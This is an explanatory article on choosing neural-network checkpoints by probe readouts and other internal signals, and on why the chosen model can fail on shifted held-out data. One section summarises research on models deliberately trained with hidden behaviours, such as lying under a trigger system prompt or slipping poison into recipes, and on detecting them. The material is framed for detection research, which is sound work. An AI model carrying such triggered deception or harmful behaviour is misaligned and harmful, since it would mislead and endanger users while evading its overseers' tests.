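# Selecting models by a probe's readout, and when the selected model fails on held-out data

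## What a readout is and how it can select a model

A readout is a number computed from the internal state of a neural network and taken as a sign of some property of that network, such as how accurate or how honest it is. People usually measure such properties by running the network on test questions and marking its answers, but a readout doesn't use the answers. Training produces many versions of a network, and developers can use a readout to score them and choose which one to keep. *Model-Centric Diagnostics* (Wu and Summa, 2026) gives three reasons for doing this: testing every version on labelled data takes compute, the labels may be scarce or private, and the test results may be misleading if the network is later used on different data.

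### Checkpoints and activations

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts a little at each step. Training software regularly saves a copy of the weights. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete model that can be run. Some developers publish the whole series. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) uses a published series of 154 checkpoints, which are closely spaced at first and then 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000.

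Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes between an input and its output, so they vary with the input even though a saved checkpoint's weights are fixed. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. An activation vector therefore belongs to one checkpoint, one input, one layer and one token.

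### Probes

A vector with thousands of entries is too large to rank models by, and a probe is one way to summarize it. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because they measure the model without changing it.

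Suppose the property is whether a statement is true. The researcher collects statements, labels each one $y=1$ (true) or $y=0$ (false), runs them through the model and records the activation vector $h$ for each. The most-studied design, according to Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, is a logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token. It computes a score $s$ and turns it into a probability $p$:

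$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Fitting the probe means finding the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The sum penalises confident mistakes. The last term, which some researchers leave out, keeps the weights small so the probe is less able to memorise its training examples. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a probe of this family is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

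*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues preprocessed activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small language model, and used them to predict with 94% accuracy whether unambiguous statements were true.

Probes on activations can differ in which layer they read, how they scale the activations, and how they combine information across tokens. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), on detecting deception, reads layer 20, rescales the activations to zero mean and unit variance, and averages over all tokens of the response except the last five. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reads layer 31 of 80 in a larger model and compares several ways of turning per-token scores into one number, including the mean, the maximum and the score at the last token. These methods are not interchangeable, since the maximum, for instance,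 tends to rise with the length of the text.

Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a good probe score shows a correlation between activations and a property, but leaves open whether the model uses that information to produce its output. The score also doesn't identify which information the probe relies on. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a truth probe's training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000 at four strengths of regularisation (the $\lambda$ term above), while the features with the largest weights changed a great deal from one strength to the next.

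Two common ways to get a single readout for a whole checkpoint from a probe are to average the probe's output over a fixed set of inputs, or to take the probe's accuracy on labelled examples, which measures how easily the property can be read from that checkpoint. Other readouts don't use a probe. Wu and Summa use the size of the gradient at the network's final layer, which is roughly how much one more training step would change that layer. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, use the average squared size of the activations.

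### AUROC

To report how well a probe separates positive examples (true statements, say) from negative ones, researchers mostly use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big[s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big]$$

The curve plots the share of positives above a cut-off against the share of negatives above it, as the cut-off moves through the scores. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) has a short proof that the area under the curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. With a handful of examples, one can calculate it by counting pairs. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement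 scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the order is inverted. Howard (2026) notes in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that a classifier with an AUROC of 0 would be perfect if its predictions were reversed. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how likely a checkpoint of the open language model OLMo 3 was to answer a question correctly. Their linear probe reached 0.73 on a set of reasoning tasks and 0.47, slightly below chance, on competition mathematics.

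AUROC's important limitation for model selection is that it measures how well a probe ranks examples within one model, not how well it ranks models. It depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves it unchanged, as *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out. For example, a probe could have an AUROC of 0.95 on each of two checkpoints even if every score were 0.2 higher on the later one. Someone who ranks the checkpoints by average probe output would keep the later one, but the AUROC does not show whether that is the better model.

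### Held-out data

Held-out data are data not used to train the model, fit the probe or select the model. They may come from the same distribution as the training data, as when one shuffles a dataset and sets a fifth of it aside. Probes tend to score very well on held-out data of this kind. With such a split, the probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets.

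The held-out data may also come from a shifted distribution, collected under other conditions. In one of the protein tasks that Nagarsekar and colleagues studied, every variant in the final test was fitter than the fittest variant in training, so the models had to extrapolate. Such a shift can make every candidate worse without harming selection, provided the best candidate stays the best. Selection can go wrong if the order of the candidates changes. The correlation between their orders before and after the shift is called the rank transfer.

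Under distribution shift, the person choosing a model also lacks a validation set that resembles the final test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) concludes that selection then requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, and that a training method for such settings is incomplete until it specifies how to select a model. The same requirement seems fair for readouts, since selecting by one assumes that whatever it tracks on the available inputs will still matter on the new ones.

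### Selection step by step

1. Build the candidate pool, the set from which one model will be kept. The pool may hold checkpoints from a single training run, as in Wu and Summa's experiments on checkpoint selection. It may also hold separately trained models: Nagarsekar and colleagues trained pools of 48 networks that differed in learning rate, weight decay, dropout, width and depth.
2. Compute the readout for every candidate on the same inputs. With a probe this means either training it once and applying it unchanged, as Liu and colleagues did with later checkpoints, or fitting a new one for each candidate. Reuse is cheaper but risky, since a probe trained at one checkpoint degrades on another, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.
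3. Apply a selection rule, the stated procedure that turns scores into a choice. "Keep the highest" is a rule, and so is "keep the first that passes 0.8". Wu and Summa keep the checkpoint with the smallest gradient norm, $\hat{t} = \arg\min_t \lVert g(\theta_t) \rVert$, where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$.
4. Test the chosen model on held-out data that nobody has touched so far.

*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of systems that detect computer intrusions, reports that the checkpoints for two published systems, Orthrus and Velox, were chosen by test metrics. The reported result is then the best of several noisy scores, so it tends to overstate the system's performance. The audit's primary rule is to keep the final checkpoint whatever its score, because that involves no selection.

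The candidates in this procedure are whole models, each with its own weights. Researchers also use readouts to choose among components inside one model, such as a layer, a token position or an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens), without changing the model's weights. Barez and colleagues describe how Arditi and co-workers searched over layers and token positions for the direction in activation space that best steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Hollinsworth and colleagues fit one probe per layer and average only the layers where the training loss falls below 0.6.

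Best-of-$n$ is different again. Here one model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, a scoring method ranks them, and the user sees the top one. The candidates are pieces of text, and the choice starts afresh with each prompt, so a bad pick spoils one answer, whereas a bad choice of checkpoint affects every answer that the model gives afterwards. (Drawing several answers does not by itself make best-of-$n$. Liu and colleagues sample between 4 and 16 answers per question and average their correctness, which measures the checkpoint and discards nothing.)

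### An example with five checkpoints

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer saves five checkpoints and trains a probe to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. The readout is the probe's average output on a fixed set of questions.

| Checkpoint | Readout | Held-out accuracy, same distribution | Held-out accuracy, shifted distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
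| A | 0.61 | 70% | 58% |
| B | 0.70 | 78% | 69% |
| C | 0.78 | 84% | 74% |
| D | 0.85 | 88% | 66% |
| E | 0.91 | 85% | 63% |

The rule "keep the highest" selects E. On held-out data from the same distribution, E gets 85% and D gets 88%, so choosing E loses a tolerable three points. On the shifted data, E gets 63%, eleven points below C.

A random pick and an oracle pick serve as reference points for these results. A random pick would, in expectation, match the pool's average accuracy, which is 81% on the same distribution and 66% on the shifted one. The oracle pick is the candidate that scores best on the held-out data, which is D on the same distribution (88%) and C on the shifted one (74%). Nobody can use the oracle pick as a selection method, because finding it requires the held-out labels that the selection has to do without. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out oracle selection as a valid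 way to benchmark for that reason.

Write $a_{\text{sel}}$ for the held-out accuracy of the selected model, $\bar{a}$ for that of the random pick and $a^{*}$ for that of the oracle pick. The share of the possible gain that the selection captured is

$$\frac{a_{\text{sel}} - \bar{a}}{a^{*} - \bar{a}},$$

which comes to $4/7$, or about 0.57, on the same distribution and $-3/8$ on the shifted one. In the shifted case the developer would have done better, on average, to draw a checkpoint from a hat.

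### Hard failure of selection

A hard failure of selection occurs when the selected candidate does no better on held-out data than a random pick, although the pool contains a better one ($a_{\text{sel}} \le \bar{a} < a^{*}$). This is a working definition, not a standard term. The closest published match is probably in Nagarsekar and colleagues, who compare their selected models with "expected uniform selection" and a "within-pool oracle", and distinguish selection failure from "lack of headroom".

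The headroom condition distinguishes a bad readout from a bad pool of checkpoints. If all five checkpoints had scored 66% on the shifted data, no selection rule could have beaten a random choice, and the developer would have had to change the training to get a better model.

A selection rule's result should be compared with both the best and the average checkpoint in the pool. Wu and Summa report that their gradient rule, with one configuration for all networks, selected checkpoints that were on average 4.24 percentage points below the best checkpoint in the final stretch of training. That would be a good result if the pool's average were ten points below its best, but no better than the average if the gap were four points.

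Real cases often come with only part of this information. *Look Closer* (2026), on detecting AI-generated images, gives an example that used ordinary benchmark accuracy, not a readout, as the selection score. Checkpoint 43 had the best mean accuracy across eight image generators, but it scored 68.03 on a separate dataset where checkpoint 16 scored 71.29. The selected model was therefore not the oracle pick. Whether it was a hard failure depends on the pool's average score, which we can't calculate from those two scores. Some of the gap may also be luck, because checkpoint 16 was found by searching for the highest score on that same separate dataset.

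Luck can also produce an apparent hard failure. In the invented pool, three of the five checkpoints (A, D and E) do no better than the 66% average on the shifted data, so a random pick would count as a hard failure three times in five. One bad pick from one pool is therefore weak evidence against a readout. A better test is to repeat the whole procedure with fresh data splits and freshly trained pools, as Nagarsekar and colleagues did 20 times on one of their protein tasks, and check whether the selected models beat a random pick on average.

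## How readouts are used to select models, and the reports that it works

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 report that a readout predicts how well a model will perform, and in two of them the researchers then used it to select models. The quantities measured range from attention patterns to the shape of the loss around a set of weights.

### Reasons for using a readout

The most obvious reason to select models with a probe is that it saves time. In a full evaluation, every checkpoint has to write out its answers before they can be marked. Liu and colleagues' probe needs only one pass over each question and no written answer. It took 0.05 hours on one OLMo 3 checkpoint, compared with 0.78 hours for a full evaluation, which makes it about 16 times faster. For a version of the model that reasons at length before answering, the probe was 232 times faster.

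These ratios leave out the set-up time. Someone first has to run the full evaluation on a set of training questions to get the labels, and then train the probe. If that took ten hours (an invented figure), saving 0.73 hours per checkpoint would make up for it by the fourteenth checkpoint. A less time-consuming alternative is to test each checkpoint on fewer questions. Liu and colleagues object that a small subset gives a biased estimate, but a random subset gives an unbiased, though noisy, one. With 400 questions, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points.

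Another reason is that the right test data may not exist yet. A developer who releases a pretrained model usually can't know which tasks people will adapt it to. Someone who downloads one may have to choose between several sets of weights before collecting any data for the new task. Both people have scores on the original task, but the model that scores best there may not be the best one for the new task.

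Finally, some properties, with deception the usual worry, may not show up in the outputs on any test that a developer thinks to run. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a language model to answer trivia questions with confident falsehoods under a particular system prompt (a standing instruction given before the conversation). On a set of broad questions, an automated judge marked 0.7% of the model's answers as misaligned when the prompt was absent and 24.7% when it was present. A developer comparing checkpoints on ordinary prompts would therefore see almost nothing wrong with this one.

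A readout helps here only if the activations also differ on ordinary prompts, and they may not. Kutsyk and Zieliński averaged the changes that fine-tuning made to the activations on neutral prompts, and listed the 100 tokens that this average change most promotes. For a model that had learned to name former German cities and then began to volunteer nationalist history, 12 tokens concerned Germany. For the lying model, none concerned falsehood. With this method, its behaviour was about as hard to detect from the activations as from the answers.

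### Choosing among checkpoints of one training run

Liu and colleagues' best probe is more elaborate than the linear kind. It is a small transformer that runs alongside the checkpoint and takes in the activations of every layer:

$$Z^{(k)} = \text{Decoder}^{(k)}\big(Z^{(k-1)} + W^{(k)} H^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $H^{(k)}$ holds the checkpoint's activations at layer $k$, $W^{(k)}$ is a learned matrix that maps them to the probe's dimension, and $Z^{(k)}$ is the probe's state. After its last layer, the probe turns its state at the question's final token into a probability that the checkpoint will answer correctly.

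The researchers trained this probe on about 29,500 questions from six benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding, and tested it on about 17,500 others. On a checkpoint from step 800,000, its AUROC averaged 0.789. A linear probe reached 0.581 and a prediction from the model's loss on the text reached 0.580, neither much better than chance. Most of the useful information was available by the middle of the network, since a probe that read only the first 16 of the 32 layers still reached 0.773.

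These figures show how well the probe sorts questions within one checkpoint, not across checkpoints. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing whether it can sort checkpoints when they damaged the same checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights and compared the probe's average prediction with the actual average score.

| Version of the checkpoint | Actual score | Predicted score |
| --- | --- | --- |
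| Original | 0.498 | 0.516 |
| Noise at 0.1 of weight size | 0.459 | 0.504 |
| Noise at 0.2 of weight size | 0.292 | 0.456 |

The probe puts the three versions in the right order, which is all that selection requires, but it greatly understates the differences between them. From the first row to the last, the score fell by 20.5 points and the predicted score by 6.0. Neighbouring checkpoints of a healthy run probably differ by far less than these three versions, so the probe would have to separate them by fractions of a point. Liu and colleagues recommend the probe as a low-compute warning of substantial degradation, and the noise test supports that use better than it supports picking the best of several good checkpoints.

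Wu and Summa did pick checkpoints. Their networks classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the readout comes from the last layer, the classifier head. For a batch of $B$ images it is the size of the gradient with respect to the head's weights:

$$\lVert g \rVert_F = \Big\lVert \tfrac{1}{B}(P - Y)Z^{\top} \Big\rVert_F$$

$Z$ holds the features that reach the head, $P$ the predicted probabilities and $Y$ the correct labels. The double bars with subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Since $P - Y$ is the network's error on each image, the readout is small when the predictions match the labels.

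The method needs no validation set, but because $Y$ appears in the formula, it does need labels for one batch, which is 64 images in most of these experiments. These labels are already available during training. But using training labels makes a small gradient ambiguous, because a network that has memorised the batch will also have one, whether or not it does well on new images.

Over the course of training, the readout and validation accuracy had an average correlation of −0.854 across seven networks. Some of this correlation would appear in any run that is going well, because accuracy tends to rise and the gradient to shrink as training goes on. Even a step counter would correlate with accuracy. Choosing a checkpoint within the last stretch of a run is a harder test. Wu and Summa smoothed the readout over the last 80 steps and kept the checkpoint where it was lowest, which produced the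 average gap of 4.24 points to the best checkpoint. When they tuned the smoothing separately for each network, the gap fell to 1.12 points and they chose the best checkpoint for three of the seven networks, but they call this tuned result an optimistic upper bound.

The readout also ranked separately trained models well. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.965 among five ResNets, and its rank correlation with performance was −0.979 among 12 models that outline objects in images. Both groups are easier to rank because they mix small models with much larger ones. Wu and Summa warn that comparisons between families, such as a ResNet against a vision transformer, remain unreliable.

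The direction of the relation also varies between kinds of model. In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, a larger gradient often went with better images, so a developer would have to select the model with the largest gradient instead of the smallest. For a new kind of model, a developer would need some labelled results to find out which rule applies.

The later version of Wu and Summa's paper, from January 2026, describes the gradient selector as the subject of a preliminary version, calls its own results preliminary and illustrative, and leaves rigorous benchmarks to a forthcoming paper.

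### Choosing a model for data it has not met

When choosing a checkpoint to fine-tune, which means to train further on a smaller and more specific dataset, the goal is to find the one that will adapt best, which may not be the one that performs best now. In *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, Munn and Wei (2025) propose to measure a checkpoint's adaptability by how many good solutions for the new task lie near its weights. They call this measure the downstream free energy.

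Free energy is a standard quantity in Bayesian statistics. For a neighbourhood $N(\theta_t)$ around the checkpoint's weights $\theta_t$, its usual form is

$$F(\theta_t) = -\log \int_{N(\theta_t)} e^{-nL(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples in the new task, $L(w)$ is the average loss on them with weights $w$, and $\varphi$ is a prior, which states how plausible each setting of the weights is before anyone sees the data. Weights that do well on the new task contribute a lot to the integral. A checkpoint with many such weights nearby therefore has a low free energy, and the selection rule is to keep the lowest.

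A model with a single weight shows what the formula trades off. Suppose the loss near the checkpoint has one dip, $L(w) = L_0 + \tfrac{a}{2}(w - w_0)^2$, where a larger $a$ means a narrower dip, and suppose the prior is flat with density 1. If the dip lies well inside the neighbourhood, the integral works out to

$$F \approx nL_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{na}{2\pi}.$$

The first term is smaller for deeper dips, and the second is smaller for wider ones. With $n = 100$, making $a$ a hundred times larger adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 100 \approx 2.3$ to the free energy, as much as raising the loss on every example by 0.023. A checkpoint near a slightly shallower but much wider dip can therefore have the lower free energy.

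Unlike a probe, this criterion doesn't read any particular layer. Munn and Wei report that developers can implement it effectively without knowing the new task or having data from it, even though $L$ is the loss on that task. They also report that the criterion reliably correlates with better performance after fine-tuning. Any version computed without those data has to assume that the pretraining data reveal something about the new task, so it should work less well the further the new task is from pretraining.

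Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, also use only the original data, but they read activations. They take the feature vectors from the next-to-last layer of an image classifier. The vectors for all the images of one class form a cloud, and the researchers measure its shape with three numbers. The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which the clouds spread in ways that matter for telling the classes apart. The effective radius $R$ measures their size, and the effective utility $\Psi$ is higher when the network has arranged them without wasteful compression. The formula in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) combines these into one number:

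$$\alpha = \Psi \cdot \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}$$

This $\alpha$ is the number of classes divided by the minimum number of dimensions a random projection of the features must keep for a linear classifier to separate the classes. A smaller $D$ raises $\alpha$, so confining the clouds to fewer directions makes the original classes easier to separate.

Networks that compressed each class more tended to do worse on classes they weren't trained on. Chou and colleagues trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 48 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and random seed for each design and optimiser. They then froze each network, trained a new linear classifier on its features for the classes of another dataset, CIFAR-100, and recorded the test accuracy. In the five designs that they plot, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.95 with the effective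 dimension on CIFAR-10, and of 0.12 to 0.76 with ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. (One sentence of their summary has the sign reversed, but the plots and the discussion of "overcompression" agree that a higher dimension is better.) Plausibly, a network that compresses each class too far discards detail that is needed to tell other classes apart. Because the researchers replaced the final layer, the experiment measures how reusable the features are, but doesn't show whether the original classifier would stay accurate if its inputs changed.

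Chou and colleagues then used the markers to choose between pretrained weights, which is a good design because they had found the pattern on other networks and other data. The PyTorch library offers two sets of ImageNet weights for many architectures, an older v1 and a newer v2. For 20 architectures, they predicted from the dimension and utility which set would do better on each of nine other image datasets. The markers were right 73.02% of the time, compared with 37.22% for choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy.

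That comparison overstates how useful the markers are. The v2 weights always have the higher ImageNet accuracy, so the rival rule always picks v2 and is right only in the 37.22% of comparisons that v2 wins. Always keeping v1, without measuring anything, would have been right about 63% of the time. The markers mostly pick v1 too. Chou and colleagues list 15 architectures individually, and both markers favour v1 in 14 of them. Over those 15, the markers are right in 97 of 135 comparisons, and always keeping v1 is right in 90. The whole difference comes from the one architecture where the markers favour v2, which did win there on eight of the nine datasets, so the result is encouraging but rests on a single case.

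In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied a sharper shift, in which models with nearly identical scores on familiar inputs follow different rules on new ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules gave the same answer on every training string. The first rule counts a string as valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The string "())(" satisfies the first rule but breaks the second. The training data contained no strings of this kind, and the researchers used 1,000 of them to test which rule each model had learned.

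The readout is an attention pattern. When a model reaches the end of a string, each attention head spreads a fixed amount of weight over the earlier tokens. Li and colleagues looked for heads that give positions where more brackets have closed than opened consistently more weight, or consistently less, than all other positions. A head counts as hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. The researchers predict that a model with at least one such head will follow the nested rule.

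On models held out from the analysis, this prediction reached an AUROC of 0.85. AUROC here measures how well a predictor ranks whole models, rather than examples within a model, so it bears directly on selection. A classifier that used 15 summary statistics of attention did slightly better, at 0.88. But a third predictor reached 0.95 using only each model's depth, width and weight decay, with no measurements of its internals.

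The ranking of the predictors changed when Li and colleagues held out every model with a given combination of depth and weight decay. The settings alone then scored 0.54, close to chance, while the head rule still scored 0.73 and the attention statistics 0.75. A developer therefore gains something from the readout when trying a new configuration, but can do without it after training many similar models. In a second population of 79 larger transformers, which turned English statements into questions, a comparable attention pattern scored 0.76.

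Li and colleagues also found that a readout can be useful without being part of the mechanism. They flattened the attention in the bracket models, so that every head spread its weight evenly. Models with one type of hierarchical head became worse at applying the nested rule to the new strings, but models with another type became better at it. The second type of head had been interfering with the rule, even though its presence predicted that a model would apply it. Such a readout can still be used to choose among finished models, as long as the association holds. Li and colleagues caution that the association may be harder to find in large models, where the tasks are less tidy and single heads matter less.

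### Choosing on one half of the prompts and scoring on the other

Kutsyk and Zieliński checked whether choosing and scoring on the same prompts had inflated their results. Their method trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behaviour in plain English. They saved a checkpoint of the adapter every 25 steps up to step 200, which gave eight candidates for each hidden behaviour. They selected among these by the share of 100 prompts on which an automated judge found a correct description. This score is based on outputs rather than a readout, but one could use the same procedure with a readout.

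1. Split the 100 prompts at random into two halves of 50.
2. Choose the checkpoint with the highest score on one half.
3. Record that checkpoint's score on the other half.
4. Repeat for 200 random splits, and report the checkpoint that wins most often.

For every behaviour, the average held-out score came within 0.003 of the score on all 100 prompts, but this mainly shows that the choice of checkpoint was stable. If the same checkpoint is chosen in every split, its average over many random halves must be close to its score on the full set, because each prompt is held out about half the time. The prompts are also all paraphrases of one question, whether the model has any unusual behaviour. Both halves therefore come from the same distribution, and the procedure can't show how the chosen checkpoint would do under a distribution shift.

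The researchers made one exception to the rule, which they disclosed. For a model that had learned to slip poison into fish recipes, step 125 won 156 of the 200 splits, but they reported step 25 because its descriptions of the behaviour were more general. They then scored step 125 on the full set, and the two steps were within a point of each other. They also took care earlier, when choosing which checkpoints to audit. For the three models whose misbehaviour had spread beyond their training examples, they chose the checkpoint by how strongly it showed the behaviour rather than by how well the adapter could describe it.

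### Which studies tested selection

Nagarsekar and colleagues found that a correlation across a pool of models does not guarantee good selection, so the kind of evidence each of the five favourable studies offers matters.

| Study | Candidates | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and Summa | Late checkpoints of seven image classifiers | Selection: gap to the best checkpoint |
| Chou and colleagues | Two sets of weights for each of 20 architectures | Selection: share of correct choices; also correlations |
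| Liu and colleagues | Language-model checkpoints | Prediction of success on single questions |
| Munn and Wei | Pretraining checkpoints | Correlation with performance after fine-tuning |
| Li and colleagues | 270 bracket models and 79 question-forming models | Prediction of each model's rule |

Chou and colleagues' selection test is easier to judge than Wu and Summa's because its reference points are known. With two candidates, a random pick is right half the time and an oracle is always right. The markers therefore captured about 46% of the possible gain over a random pick, counted in correct choices, and always keeping v1 would have captured about 26%. Wu and Summa's 4.24 points measure only the distance to the oracle.

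Of the other three, Li and colleagues come closest to testing selection. Among their two- and three-layer bracket models with a hierarchical head, 96% applied the nested rule to most of the unseen strings. A developer who chose any model with such a head would therefore nearly always have got the nested rule. The improvement over choosing at random depends on how common that rule was in the whole pool of models.

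## The mathematics of picking the highest-scoring model

A developer's gain from keeping the highest-scoring model depends on how closely the readout follows quality across the pool, how much the candidates differ in quality, and how many candidates there are. If readout and quality follow a normal distribution, the expected gain is the product of three numbers, one for each of these factors.

### The expected gain

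Suppose a pool holds $K$ candidates, and candidate $i$ has a readout $S_i$ and a held-out quality $Q_i$, such as its accuracy on new data. Assume that the pairs $(S_i, Q_i)$ are independent draws from a joint normal distribution, so each quantity follows a bell curve and the two are related by a straight line with some scatter around it. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of quality, and let $r$ be the correlation between readout and quality across candidates. Let $Z_i$ be the standardized readout, which is $S_i$ minus the mean readout, divided by the standard deviation of the readouts.

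1. Among candidates with the same readout $z$, the average quality is $\mu + r\sigma z$. This is the regression line of quality on the readout.
2. The rule "keep the highest" picks the largest of $K$ standard normal draws. Call the expected value of that largest draw $e_K$.
3. Putting $e_K$ in place of $z$ gives the expected quality of the selected model. A random pick has expected quality $\mu$, so the expected gain over a random pick is

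$$E[Q_{\text{sel}}] - \mu = r\,\sigma\,e_K .$$

An oracle pick corresponds to $r = 1$ and gains $\sigma e_K$. On average, then, selection captures a share $r$ of the possible gain.

No simple formula gives $e_K$, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it by numerical integration. It is 1.16 for 5 candidates, 1.54 for 10, 2.23 for 48, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. For a pool of 48 whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the formula gives these results:

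| Correlation $r$ | Expected gain in units of $\sigma$ | Expected gain in points | Chance that one pick falls below the pool's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (oracle) | 2.23 | 6.7 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 1.56 | 4.7 | about 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 2.0 | about 24% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.1 | −0.22 | −0.7 | about 59% |

The last column gives the chance of a hard failure in a single pool, calculated from the same normal model. At $r = 0.3$, the readout helps on average, but a hard failure still occurs in about one pool in four. At $r = -0.1$, the selected model is worse than a random pick by less than a point on average, so a developer would need many pools to notice.

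Animal and plant breeders use the same formula, which Walsh (2020) writes in *Short-Term Selection Response* as $R = i\,r_{uA}\,\sigma_A$, where $R$ is the response to selection, $i$ is the intensity of selection, $r_{uA}$ is the accuracy of the measure, and $\sigma_A$ is the spread of breeding values. Breeders usually keep the top fraction of a large population, and their standard formula for $i$ gives too high a value for a small pool. For the top one in 48, it gives 2.41 instead of 2.23. Walsh (2013) explains why with an example of 100 observations split at random into ten groups of ten. The best observations from each group are, on average, less extreme than the best ten of the whole hundred, because some groups contain none of those ten.

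Since $e_K$ grows slowly, a better readout often increases the gain more than a bigger pool does. Doubling the pool from 48 to 96 raises $e_K$ from 2.23 to 2.49, which adds 0.18$\sigma$ to the gain at $r = 0.7$. Raising $r$ from 0.7 to 0.8 with the pool of 48 adds 0.22$\sigma$ and requires no extra training runs.

### What the correlation has to measure

The $r$ in the formula is a correlation between models. A high AUROC within each model doesn't guarantee it, and a small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a probe predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, and its score for model $k$ on question $x$ is

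$$s_k(x) = c_k + d\,y_k(x) + \varepsilon .$$

Here $y_k(x)$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with standard deviation 1, and $c_k$ is an offset that raises or lowers all of model $k$'s scores. The AUROC within each model is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 2.33$, it is 0.95 for every model, whatever the offset.

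Now take the average score over many questions as the readout for the whole model. It equals $c_k + d\,a_k$, where $a_k$ is the model's accuracy. If the offsets have standard deviation $\sigma_c$ and are unrelated to accuracy, the correlation across models is

$$r = \frac{d\,\sigma_a}{\sqrt{d^2\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2}} .$$

When accuracies differ by a standard deviation of 0.03 (three points), offsets with a standard deviation of 0.07 lower $r$ to 0.71, and offsets of 0.3 lower it to 0.23. Within every model, correct and incorrect answers are still 2.33 apart and the AUROC is 0.95. Separating correct answers from incorrect ones is easier than detecting a three-point difference in accuracy between models, so an offset too small to matter for the first task can make the second unreliable. If less accurate models have higher offsets, $r$ can be negative.

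The correlation also has to hold on the data where the model will be used. Nagarsekar and colleagues measure rank transfer as the Spearman correlation between validation loss and deployment loss, and the same measure works for any selection score. Spearman's correlation compares only rankings, but for jointly normal quantities it is close to the ordinary correlation (an $r$ of 0.7 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.68). The table's values of 0.7, 0 and −0.1 are realistic, since the researchers found rank correlations from −0.10 to 0.77 for ordinary validation across their tasks.

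Some readouts predict only a model's generalisation gap, which is how much higher its loss is on new data than on its training data. The loss on new data is the training loss plus this gap. For example, one network might have a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.20, for a total of 0.30, while another has a training loss of 0.35 and a gap of 0.05, for a total of 0.40. A readout that predicts the gap perfectly would select the second network, which is worse. Nagarsekar and colleagues give this as one reason why selection by such signals fails. Such signals are most misleading when networks have small gaps because they have learned little.

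Finally, a high $r$ can come entirely from differences that are easy to see. Suppose half of a pool of 48 models sits ten points below the average accuracy and half sits ten points above, with a spread of 2 points inside each half. A readout that separates the halves perfectly, but carries no information within them, has a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. The formula gives a gain of 22 points because it assumes a normal distribution, which this pool doesn't have. The real gain is 10, because the pick is an average member of the better half. A developer who had already discarded the weaker half would gain nothing from this readout, so the correlation should be measured among only the models that are serious contenders.

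### Over-fitting the selection score

Any score computed from a finite sample contains noise, and selecting the highest score also selects for favourable noise. Suppose the score is accuracy on 400 validation questions, and the 48 candidates have true accuracies around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The sampling noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, so the correlation between measured and true accuracy is $r = 3/\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2} = 0.83$. On average, the winner appears to be 8.1 points better than the pool's average but is actually 5.6 points better, so the selection still works well.

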